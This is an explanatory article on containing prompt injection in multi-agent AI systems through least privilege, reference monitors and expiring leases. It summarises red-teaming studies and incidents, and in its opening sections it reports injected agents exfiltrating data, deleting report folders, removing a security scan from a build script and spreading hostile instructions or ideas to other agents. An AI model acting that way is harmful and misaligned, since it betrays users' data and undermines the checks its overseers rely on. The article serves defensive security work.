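# Least privilege and leases for AI agents: limiting access to tools, shared memory and workspaces to contain injected instructions

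## How an injected instruction spreads from one agent to another

Least privilege is the long-standing computer security principle that a component should have only the access its legitimate task needs. A lease is access that ends automatically at a set time, or after a set event or number of uses, unless someone renews it. Engineers apply both to AI agents because attackers can plant text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, and agents that work together can pass the instruction on. Limiting access reduces the harm that follows but does not stop an agent from making that mistake.

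### Agents, memory and planted text

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one to fetch a web page, open a file or send an email, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The text the model receives in each round is its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The context has a limited length and usually vanishes when a session ends, so developers add persistent memory in the form of files or database entries that the program saves and loads again later. A workspace is the folder or sandbox where one or more agents keep their working files. A shared artifact is any file, memory entry or message that one agent writes and another reads.

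An injected instruction is text planted in content that an agent reads, written so that the agent takes it as a command. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a form of social engineering and links it to a change in conversations, which in early chat systems were between one user and one model but may now include material from many sources, including the open internet. An attacker can therefore inject instructions without a password by leaving text where an agent will read it.

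Injected instructions already appear on public web pages and in résumés, though most are crude. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence team searched a web archive with two to three billion public pages per monthly snapshot and found mainly pranks, self-promotion and requests that AI systems stay away. Attempts at theft or destruction were few and unsophisticated, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study that found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés.

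### Why a model mistakes data for commands

A well-built database program keeps commands and data in separate channels, so it treats a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives its whole context as one sequence and infers from wording and position which parts call for action. Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to respect the marks. But the model interprets the marks through the same learned process as the rest of its input, so training makes it less likely to follow an injected instruction but can't rule it out. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) summarises a report on government use of AI by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, which similarly concludes that models do not separate instructions from other data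 and that training alone gives insufficient protection.

Another difficulty, which better training may not remove, is that users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the bug in this ticket" expects it to follow the steps in the ticket, so the agent has to judge which of those steps the user would endorse.

Injections are now much less likely to succeed. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an internal model that searches for injections automatically. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than in something the model reads. The newest model also exceeded 97% accuracy on several tests of indirect injection through browsing and developer tools. However,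 The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeeded.

Anthropic's results are similar. In June 2026 it published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, in which the attacker adjusts after each failure, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the previous model, Opus 4.8, was 2.09%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Resistance to indirect injection improved again in the September successor, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

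These percentages depend on the attacker as well as the model. On one set of scenarios, GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one of them is no longer very informative.

Repeated attempts also make a successful injection more likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 3.8% and *n* = 100, that is about 98%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent: a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. But an agent that reads the web all day gives attackers many attempts. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved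 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

### Three agents and one planted instruction

In this example, a small company runs three agents. The Reader fetches web pages about the company's market and writes notes into a shared folder. The Planner turns the notes into a task file. The Publisher carries out the tasks in that file, and it can open the customer list and send email. An attacker who wants the customer list has planted an instruction on a web page that the Reader is likely to visit.

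The Reader fetches the page, and the planted text enters its context. If the Reader treats the text as a command, it can't send email because it has no email tool, but it can record the attacker's request in its notes as something the company needs to do. This is hop 1, where a hop is one successful transmission to a further agent, counted from the planted text. At hop 2, the Planner reads the notes. Because they come from the Reader's folder, nothing in them points to an outside website any longer, and the Planner adds the request to the task file. At hop 3, the Publisher reads the task file and emails the customer list to the attacker.

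The instruction gained credibility at each hop because every agent received it from a more trusted place than the one before. It also gained access to email when it reached the Publisher. The Reader, which uses the open web, cannot send email, and the Publisher never uses the web, so a reviewer who looked at either agent alone might well approve it. The Publisher was doing its job when it carried out the task file.

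Published injection rates cover only part of the risk to a team of agents, because they mostly measure how a model treats hostile content on first contact, which here is the Reader's position. The Planner and the Publisher each have their own probability of acting on what reaches them, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of all three. In a hypothetical example, if the Reader follows the instructions on one planted page in a hundred, and the Planner and the Publisher each act on half of what then reaches them, one planted page in 400 ends with a stolen customer list. Halving either the Reader's rate or the Planner's would halve the total.

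Once an agent has accepted an instruction, the instruction can persist in that agent, for instance because the Reader saves it to memory and acts on it again the next morning. It can also propagate, which means it reaches another agent. Either can happen without the other. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found in February 2026 that 31 companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant themselves in the memory of people's assistants. They aimed only to stay in each assistant, not to spread to others. The security company Radware listed persistence and propagation separately when it described ZombieAgent, a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that one use of the flaw stored a command in ChatGPT's memory and another used the victim's inbox to spread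 further. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Planting an injected instruction in an agent's memory seems to be harder than exploiting one already there. In tests on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, outside content could not easily get an agent to overwrite its own memory files, but instructions already in those files could steer both the current session and later ones. An agent with such instructions in its memory can keep infecting others long after the web page they came from has disappeared.

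### The routes between agents

An injected instruction spreads most directly through a message. When one agent messages another, the text immediately enters the recipient's context, often where a user's request would normally appear. *Prompt Infection* (Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this with a malicious instruction that replicated itself from agent to agent in a simulated team.

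Agents can also pass injected instructions to each other through a shared store, such as a folder, memory file or database. The Reader's notes and the Planner's task file are both examples. The agent that writes the instruction and the agent that reads it don't need to run at the same time, because the text stays in the store. It reaches any agent that opens the file afterwards, even one added to the team a month later.

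Instructions can spread by a third route when someone sends a document to a colleague or customer whose own assistant then reads it. Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by Håkon Måløy with Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document led Copilot to alter the text it was drafting and to copy the instructions into the result. The new document could then infect others without the original. No single administrator oversees such a chain. If the Publisher attaches an infected file to an email, hop 4 happens at another company, under permissions that the first company does not set or see.

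The best-known early demonstration is Morris II, a worm that used an email assistant's database and outgoing mail. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* reports that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built it in 2024, named it after the internet worm of 1988 and tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. A malicious email entered the database from which the assistant retrieves past messages when it writes new ones, so the instruction persisted there. The assistant then spread the instruction by producing emails that contained both the malicious text and sensitive information.

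### What the tests of 2026 observed

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. GPT-Red had found injections that made an agent carry out the attacker's task and also copy the injected text somewhere others could read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes four cases. One agent, which a user had asked to answer an email, included the injection in its reply. Another deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. A third removed a security scan from a build script, which controls how a program is assembled. A fourth read a series of Slack messages, sent messages of its own and reposted the injection. The Slack test used GPT-5.5. The email and file tests used research models derived from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (CBINEWS, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, 2026).

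OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. Its published examples show one agent reproducing the text, but none shows a second agent reading it. OpenAI has since added self-reproduction to the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, so later models should be harder to use this way.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies the later hops, from one agent to the next, using ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. The first set-up was a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace, memory files and private messages. The experimenters put the idea in one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. After 30 turns, a second model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the idea, counted as infection.

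Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A call for AI dominance over humans took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Some agents that adopted an idea dropped their coding work and altered shared files to preserve it. Adoption fell sharply when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who had to pass the idea to the rest, although the experimenters had selected the ideas in an easier arrangement, where the first agent could reach more teammates directly.

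The second set-up was a chain in which two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so only their files carried over to the next meeting. Here the researchers tested four concrete actions as well as ideas: leaving an advertisement in a file, tampering with saved code, deleting a user's files and running an unknown installation script. They found versions of all four that spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly level. Some ideas kept spreading just as well, but their content drifted until agents were passing on little of the original message.

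How often an infected agent passed the instruction on depended heavily on where it had stored it. Each agent had a file that the software loads into its standing instructions at every start. The 88% of infected agents that stored the instruction in this file passed it on in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that stored it only in other files, mostly because they never brought it up. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an infection transmitted with probability *p* per meeting tends to grow exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. That threshold is about two others at 55% and about six at 17%.

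Several of their findings point to a smaller risk than those numbers suggest. The numbers come from the payloads that had spread best in earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all transmission. Agents with work to do spread the infection less, often because they got distracted and didn't mention it. The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the same methods failed to produce an infection. In records of the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no very successful spread.

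The two sets of evidence cover different parts of the chain. OpenAI's cases begin with hostile content and stop when the first agent has copied it. The *Mind Viruses* experiments begin with an agent that the experimenters infected by hand, and measure what happens next. Neither covers the whole path from a planted web page through a Reader, a Planner and a Publisher. Such a chain seems possible, and with current models it would probably break somewhere in most cases, but how often it would break in a deployed system is unknown.

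"Usually" is a weak guarantee for anyone running agents today, and it gets weaker as agents gain access to more files, websites and other agents. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Nikhil Kandpal, who helped to build GPT-Red, observes that with such access "the blast radius also grows". Limiting access starts from the assumption that some agent will eventually obey an injected instruction. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the situation to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits what the worker can give away. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen at a given moment through the tools and credentials it can reach. The company with three agents therefore needs to know whether the Publisher can reach both the customer list and an outside address when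 it opens the task file.

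## Least privilege: what an agent is able to do with its tools

Least privilege comes from the shared computers of the 1970s, which held many people's files. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and explained that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It therefore works even when nobody recognises an attack. This suits agents, because they can obey an injected instruction without any outward sign of trouble.

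### What "may use email" permits

An agent acts through tool calls. Each call has a tool (email), an operation (send), a resource (the file to attach) and arguments (the recipient and the covering text). The agent's authority is the set *A* of calls that would take effect if it tried them now. Let *N* be the set of calls its task needs. Least privilege means keeping *A* as close to *N* as possible, because an attacker could use any call in *A* that the task doesn't need.

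Suppose that the Publisher's task is to email a weekly report to the sales director. Three grants would let it do so:

| Grant | Operation | Resource | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| May use email | Any | Any file | Any recipient, any text |
| May send reports by email | Send | Files in the reports folder | Any recipient, any text |
| May send this report to this address | Send | This week's report | The sales director, any text |

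With the broadest grant, a deceived Publisher can send the customer list to anyone. A grant that limits attachments to the reports folder still allows the theft, because the Publisher can open the list and paste it into the covering text. Only the narrowest grant, which fixes the recipient, prevents the theft.

Permissions that ignore arguments have failed in practice. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) review 11 real attacks on agents and judge that six violated least privilege. In one, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Because ping accepted any address, an instruction injected into a code file could make the agent use it to leak secret keys. The researchers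 propose restricting ping to trusted or user-approved domains, which keeps the command available.

Deciding what belongs in *N* is harder. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any tool call, or any message to another agent, outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. By that definition, the Publisher escalates its privileges when it emails the customer list, even if it has permission to use email. But they concede that the minimal set is often unknown in advance. It also changes with every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Within the user's account, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue,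 the agent no longer needs to write in GitLab. Developers therefore work with an approximation of *N*, which they write by hand or have software infer from the request.

### Installed, reachable, permitted and offered

A tool is installed if its code is in the agent's software, and reachable if a call to it would work because the necessary credential and network connection exist. It is permitted if a rule allows the call, and offered if the program has put a description of it into the model's context. A tool often meets some of these conditions but not others. For example, the Publisher's email package might include a function that exports the whole mailbox. The company's mail password makes the function reachable, although no manager has permitted its use and the developer has left it off the list the model receives.

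Leaving a tool off the list an agent sees makes a call less likely but doesn't block it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a hidden tool still needs a check if the agent can call it. A rule that nothing enforces has the same weakness. An agent's authority therefore includes everything it can reach except what some mechanism blocks.

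Credentials usually give an agent access to much more than its task requires. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project, using a service credential that can read many projects. The server treats a request for any of them as valid because it has no information about which project the agent is supposed to be working on.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

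The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limits into its instructions. The model then has to enforce them while reading text that an attacker has written to get around them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a model that refuses forbidden access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

Millstone and colleagues compared written rules with an external check on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. With minimal instructions, 63.3% of runs failed. Adding six data-handling rules to the instructions reduced this only to 57.6%, and adding an external check to the rules reduced it to 0.2%.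 When each family of related tasks counts equally, adding the check lowered the failure rate by 41 percentage points compared with the rules alone (95% confidence interval 28 to 55).

The rules mostly changed the agents' answers. Exact disclosures fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules. Adding a second model to review the agent's answers did little better on the overall measure, with 58.6% of reviewed runs failing in tests with Sonnet. The review took place after the data had reached the agent and any forbidden change had been made.

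The external check also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since the policy refused or held the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks. The researchers work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system, and they chose tasks where the policy would usually have to intervene. The results therefore don't show how often such a check would interfere with ordinary work. They also don't measure protection between agents, because the check doesn't cover messages between them. They do show that an agent can keep a secret out of its answer after reading it or acting on it.

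### One call through a reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every tool call and refuses those without a valid grant. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses a prototype to show how such a check can work. Each of the prototype's permissions pairs an action with a set of resources, such as "read" with "calendar, June 2026". The resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year covers all its months.

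Suppose a user has granted an agent permission to read June's events in a calendar, and the agent requests the events for July. AC4A intercepts the request before it reaches the calendar. A function supplied by the calendar's developer translates the request and its arguments into the permission it needs, which is to read July 2026. AC4A then subtracts the resources the user has granted for that action from the resources the request needs, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Here all of July is left, so AC4A refuses and returns an error to the agent. A request to add an event on 29 June also fails, because the user has granted permission to read events but not to create them.

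Sharma and Grossman tried the system on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that particular flight. It needed separate permission to read the credit card. The researchers deliberately triggered forbidden requests, so the demonstrations don't measure how often attacks succeed.

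The check relies on an accurate translation. If the calendar's developer declares that a request reads January when it reads until the middle of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit and won't detect the error. Some useful limits are also awkward to express, such as allowing only purchases below $200.

Other monitors take more into account. In *AgentGuard*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), about ten lines of added code send the details of each tool call to a separate server, which allows the call, denies it or passes it to a person for review. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination address and what has already happened in the session. Such a rule could let the Publisher email only the sales director, and only if it had not opened the customer list earlier in the session. Luo and colleagues report no measurements, and they leave protection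 for teams of agents to future work.

All this depends on complete mediation, which means that no access bypasses the monitor. If the Publisher can also run shell commands, it can start a mail program directly and avoid a check that covers only its email tool. Another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless a rule allows it. Recent systems don't always follow this principle. AC4A leaves web page elements visible if its configuration doesn't mention them. SEAgent, the monitor that Ji and colleagues built, allows a call when none of its rules match. If someone forgets a rule in such a system, access stays open, and nobody is likely to notice because everything still works.

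### The confused deputy

Even a perfect monitor can approve a harmful call if the agent making it has permission. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

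Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with its own permission and debugging output with the user's, but it had no way to specify which permission it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority for someone else's purpose. The Publisher becomes one when it follows the task file and opens the customer list.

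Ji and colleagues produced the same effect between agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. A search agent had no access to the front door, but it could message a smart-lock agent that did. The lock agent opened the door when the search agent asked it to. The attack worked both when the search agent was malicious and when it was harmless but had read an injected instruction. Limiting the search agent's tools would not have helped unless the limits also covered which agents it could message.

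Hardy's solution was a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. The user has no ticket for the billing file, so they cannot pass one on. Similarly, the Planner could send each task with tickets for the files that task involves. It has no ticket for the customer list, so it could not send one.

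That transfers only partly to agents. In a compiler, a programmer decides in advance which ticket each write will use. If the Publisher also holds a ticket for the customer list, because it sometimes updates customers' details, an injected instruction could lead the model to use that one. The program around the model would have to block every ticket except those that came with the current task.

### Dangerous combinations

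Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. A single tool can provide all three, as did a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read public issues that anyone might write, open private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see.

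The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in 2025, is similar but covers more than theft. It lets an agent have at most two of three properties in a session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check validates its actions. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The rule therefore restricts an agent that could be tricked into deleting company records, which requires no outside communication. However, it still allows an agent that reads the web and can delete a folder of public material, since that agent has only two of the properties.

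Both rules are simple to apply to a single agent but easy to misapply to a team. The Reader and the Publisher each pass when checked separately, although together they have everything the attacker needs. The rules work here only if whoever applies them counts the Planner's task file as untrusted content. Coding tools already divide work in this way. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity. A web page led the main agent to collect credentials from the user's workspace, and a subagent with a browser then sent them out.

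### What a worm can do within its permissions

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested how far ordinary permissions contain an instruction that spreads by itself. They worked with three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the maintainers prepared fixes. An agent that had read a planted message stored it in a file that the framework loaded on a schedule. When the file came up again, the agent posted the message to a channel that it shared with other agents. In one framework, the researchers repeated the attack with different tools switched off:

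| Tools available | Persisted in the agent | Spread to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| File writing and messaging | Yes | Yes |
| File writing only | Yes | No |
| Messaging only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Only the last configuration stopped both, but Zha and Wang report that it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. They conclude that permissions cannot separate legitimate uses of a tool from those induced by an attacker. In their view, the order of events must also be controlled, and they propose a defence that stops tainted files from re-entering an agent's context while the agent can still take high-risk actions.

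The test is too coarse to support such a general conclusion. It reports yes or no for each configuration, without the number of trials, and the two models used in the attacks, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones. More importantly, it only switched whole tools on or off. It didn't include an agent that could write files other than the one the framework loads automatically, or an agent that could message one named colleague but not a shared channel. Either restriction might have broken the chain while leaving the agent able to work.

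Their conclusion is correct in a narrower case, where the attacker wants a call that the task also needs. A monitor that checks only the tool, operation, resource and arguments can't distinguish two calls that match in all four, so it must allow both or refuse both. But most thefts require something the task does not. The Publisher never needs to email a stranger, so a narrow grant stops the theft without having to judge who is behind the request.

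Spreading an instruction, by contrast, often requires only the access an agent already needs for its job. The Reader has to write notes in its own words, and a note containing the attacker's request uses the same tool and folder as any other note. The Planner's job is to turn notes into tasks. Even the Publisher's narrowest grant lets it choose the covering text, which could carry the instruction to the sales director's assistant. Least privilege can therefore prevent the theft at hop 3 without stopping the instruction from spreading at hops 1 and 2.

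Tool arguments that come from untrusted content cause the same difficulty. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent used the right tools in the right order but gave access to the wrong person. A grant could have restricted the call to the correct ID only if the homeowner had supplied that ID separately.

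However, access control can take a session's history into account. AgentGuard's rules can refer to earlier calls. SEAgent records which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another, and one of its rules blocks sensitive actions that follow a result from an unverified outside source. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, which included the standard injection attack collections InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The limitation Zha and Wang found applies to permissions that stay the same regardless of what the agent has just read or done.

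The 1975 paper had already treated the rules for changing access as equal in importance to the rules for setting it. Permission to open the customer list is harmless while the Publisher corrects a customer's address but dangerous while it carries out an unfamiliar task. AC4A cannot make that distinction by itself, because its permissions last until someone removes them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user lets an agent change one calendar event, and the agent can then delete another event on the same day at any later time. They suggest permissions that expire after a single use, but leave open who should decide when a permission ends.

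## Leases: access that ends with the step that needed it

A lease sets in advance when an agent's access ends, so nobody has to remember to remove it. It must specify who holds it, which operation it allows, on which resource, what ends it, and how it can be renewed. For example, a lease on the customer list might let the Publisher edit one customer's entry until it has saved one correction. Only a member of staff could renew the lease, by opening another correction request.

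Allowlists, sessions and locks each do part of what a lease does. An allowlist names what an agent may use, but its entries don't expire, so a tool listed in the morning is still available at night. A session ends when the user logs out or the task finishes, but all the access in it ends at once, so the Publisher would keep the customer list through every later step of its session. A lock gives one program exclusive use of a file until that program releases it, so a program that crashes can block the file indefinitely. A lease need not be exclusive, and it ends whether or not the holder releases it.

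A one-off approval, where a person allows a single call, is the mechanism closest to a lease. It works like a lease that covers one use and can't be renewed. But a person who has to approve every call in a long step soon stops reading the requests. A lease can avoid this by covering the whole step with one decision.

### The original leases

Leases began as a way to keep copies of files up to date. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) considered workstations that read files from a central server. A workstation works faster if it keeps a local copy of a file, but the copy becomes out of date as soon as someone changes the original. A lease lasts for a fixed term, during which the server does not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.

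In their example, a workstation runs the typesetting program LaTeX and receives a 10-second lease on the program file. If it runs LaTeX again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to extend the lease first. If an administrator installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder and delays the change until all have replied. If a workstation has crashed and can't reply, the server waits only until that workstation's lease expires.

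The server thus regains control of the file without the holder's cooperation. Other systems of the time could not do this. The later version of the Andrew file system, for example, in effect gave workstations leases that never expired and relied on the server to tell them about changes. If the message failed to arrive, a workstation could keep using an outdated copy, and it checked for this only every ten minutes.

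Short terms limit such delays but require more frequent extensions. Using measurements from their own system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that for a file only one workstation was using, a 10-second term would cut the traffic needed for consistency to a tenth of what checking at every read would cause. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with an unlimited term. Agents face the same trade-off, but these figures don't apply to them because renewing an agent's lease may require a person's decision and not just a network message.

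The 1989 design also assumed that lease holders were honest. It allowed for crashed machines and lost messages, but it relied on each workstation to check its own lease and stop using its copy when the term ended. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction can't be trusted to do this, so the reference monitor has to check the lease at every call. This also makes clock errors less of a problem, because the monitor needs only its own clock. In the 1989 design, a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease that the server considered expired.

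### Endings by clock and by number of uses

The simplest way to end access is with a time limit. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a banking agent whose permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance. The paper's monitor, also called AgentCap, issues the permission as a signed token that names the agent, the action, the resource and the session, so another agent can't use a copy.

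However, a 30-second limit isn't tied to how long the task takes. If the permission ends only when the time runs out, an agent that pays a bill in two seconds keeps it for another 28, and one waiting for a slow server may lose it before it can pay.

Counting uses avoids the first difficulty, since the permission ends once the agent has paid. But a single-use token doesn't guarantee a single payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The transfer goes through, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent concludes that the transfer may have failed and asks for permission again. If the issuer has recorded only that the old token was used, it issues a new one, and the user pays twice.

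Agents often repeat a request when they don't know whether the first one worked. Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, and the agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation went missing and 24% after a restart or a handover to another worker. These repeats happened without an attacker, but an attacker who can make a tool's reply ambiguous could also cause them.

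The proposed solution, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's approval instead of the token. A permanent record links the approval to the exact action and the number of uses allowed, so a repeated request leads back to the same record. CapLease marks a use as taken before it makes the call. If the system then crashes, it retries with the same reference number, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of making another transfer. In tests on the 282 actions, neither fresh requests nor simultaneous ones exceeded the limit. An ordinary server database with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the record, not from a special kind of token. If the bank ignores the reference number, a retry can still make a second transfer.

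Limiting how many times a permission can be used does not control which call uses it. If the Publisher can send one email and the injected instruction takes effect first, the attacker receives the email and the sales director gets nothing. Allowing the Publisher to email only the sales director prevents this, and neither a time limit nor a limit on uses can replace that restriction.

### Leases that end when the agent changes

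A user who grants an agent access has judged it with the instructions, tools and memory it had at the time. Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* when the grant should survive a change in any of these. In their example, a user authorises a coding agent to diagnose a failing test. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a rule for itself, or replaces a local test program with one that uses the network. If the grant continues, the changed agent keeps access that the user gave to the agent as it was before.

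Their lease specifies a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, and the types of effect and number of actions allowed. It comes with a list of changes that leave it in force. Any other change suspends it before the next protected action, even if the original grant covered that action. A separate ceiling *B* is the largest set of effects the user is willing to allow. If the system proposes that the agent now have authority *P*, the agent receives *P* ∩ *B*, the part of *P* within the ceiling.

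Within the ceiling, an agent's authority can shrink at any time and can grow when evidence supports it, such as a record of passed tests. Zhang and Zhang call this earned authority. Evidence never raises the ceiling, because the agent may be able to produce the evidence itself. An agent that passes every test may also still obey an instruction hidden in a web page, because the tests only show that it can program.

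They list six kinds of relevant change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's control | A new model, instruction or memory entry |
| Its tools | Network access or a new credential |
| Delegation | A new subagent |
| The phase of the task | From testing code to publishing it |
| The status of content | An email or web page becomes a lasting instruction |
| The safeguards | A weaker sandbox or approval rule |

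A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent can stay the same while its next action becomes much harder to undo. A change in the status of content matters most for injected instructions. If the Reader saved text from a web page into its memory, a lease that depends on that status could suspend the Reader's access until someone had reviewed the entry. But an agent that obeys an instruction as soon as it reads it, without saving it, might not count as changed.

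Zhang and Zhang prove that no change can take an agent's effects beyond the ceilings the user has issued. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that agents delegate only part of the access they hold, and that the monitor's description of the agent includes everything the agent can do. The guarantee can fail without the last condition. In their example, an agent's software loads a new network service that is missing from the monitor's description. The monitor applies its rules correctly to this outdated description, and a test program sends its output to the new service under a lease that allowed only local tests.

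They have not built or measured such a system, and its usefulness would depend largely on which changes a lease permits. A lease that ended whenever a single byte changed would constantly interrupt harmless work, while one that ended only when the list of tools changed would stay in force despite new memories, new phases and weakened safeguards.

Systems can combine several ways of ending a lease. AgentCap, for example, also tracks a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused request or abnormal result. The agent loses permission to make changes after two such events in a row and all its permissions after three. In the banking example, where sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, a single event would stop payments until about 80 normal results had restored the score. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced successful attacks to zero on both AgentDojo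 and InjecAgent. That result doesn't show how much the leases contributed, because AgentCap also refuses sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, if they come only from untrusted content.

### One lease in PORTICO

A lease fits a step most closely when it ends on an event that marks the step as finished. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used such events as the basis for PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents. "Lingering authority" is temporary access that remains available after the part of the task that justified it is over.

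In the main example, a programmer asks an agent to add an optional timeout to a program. The work starts in the file that handles the program's interface and then has to continue in a second file, which converts data for storage or transmission. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract that lists what the agent can use from the beginning (the interface file and its test), what it can request later (the conversion file and its test), what it can never have (packaging notes, among other things) and which events end access granted on request. PORTICO turns the contract into rules that it can check mechanically.

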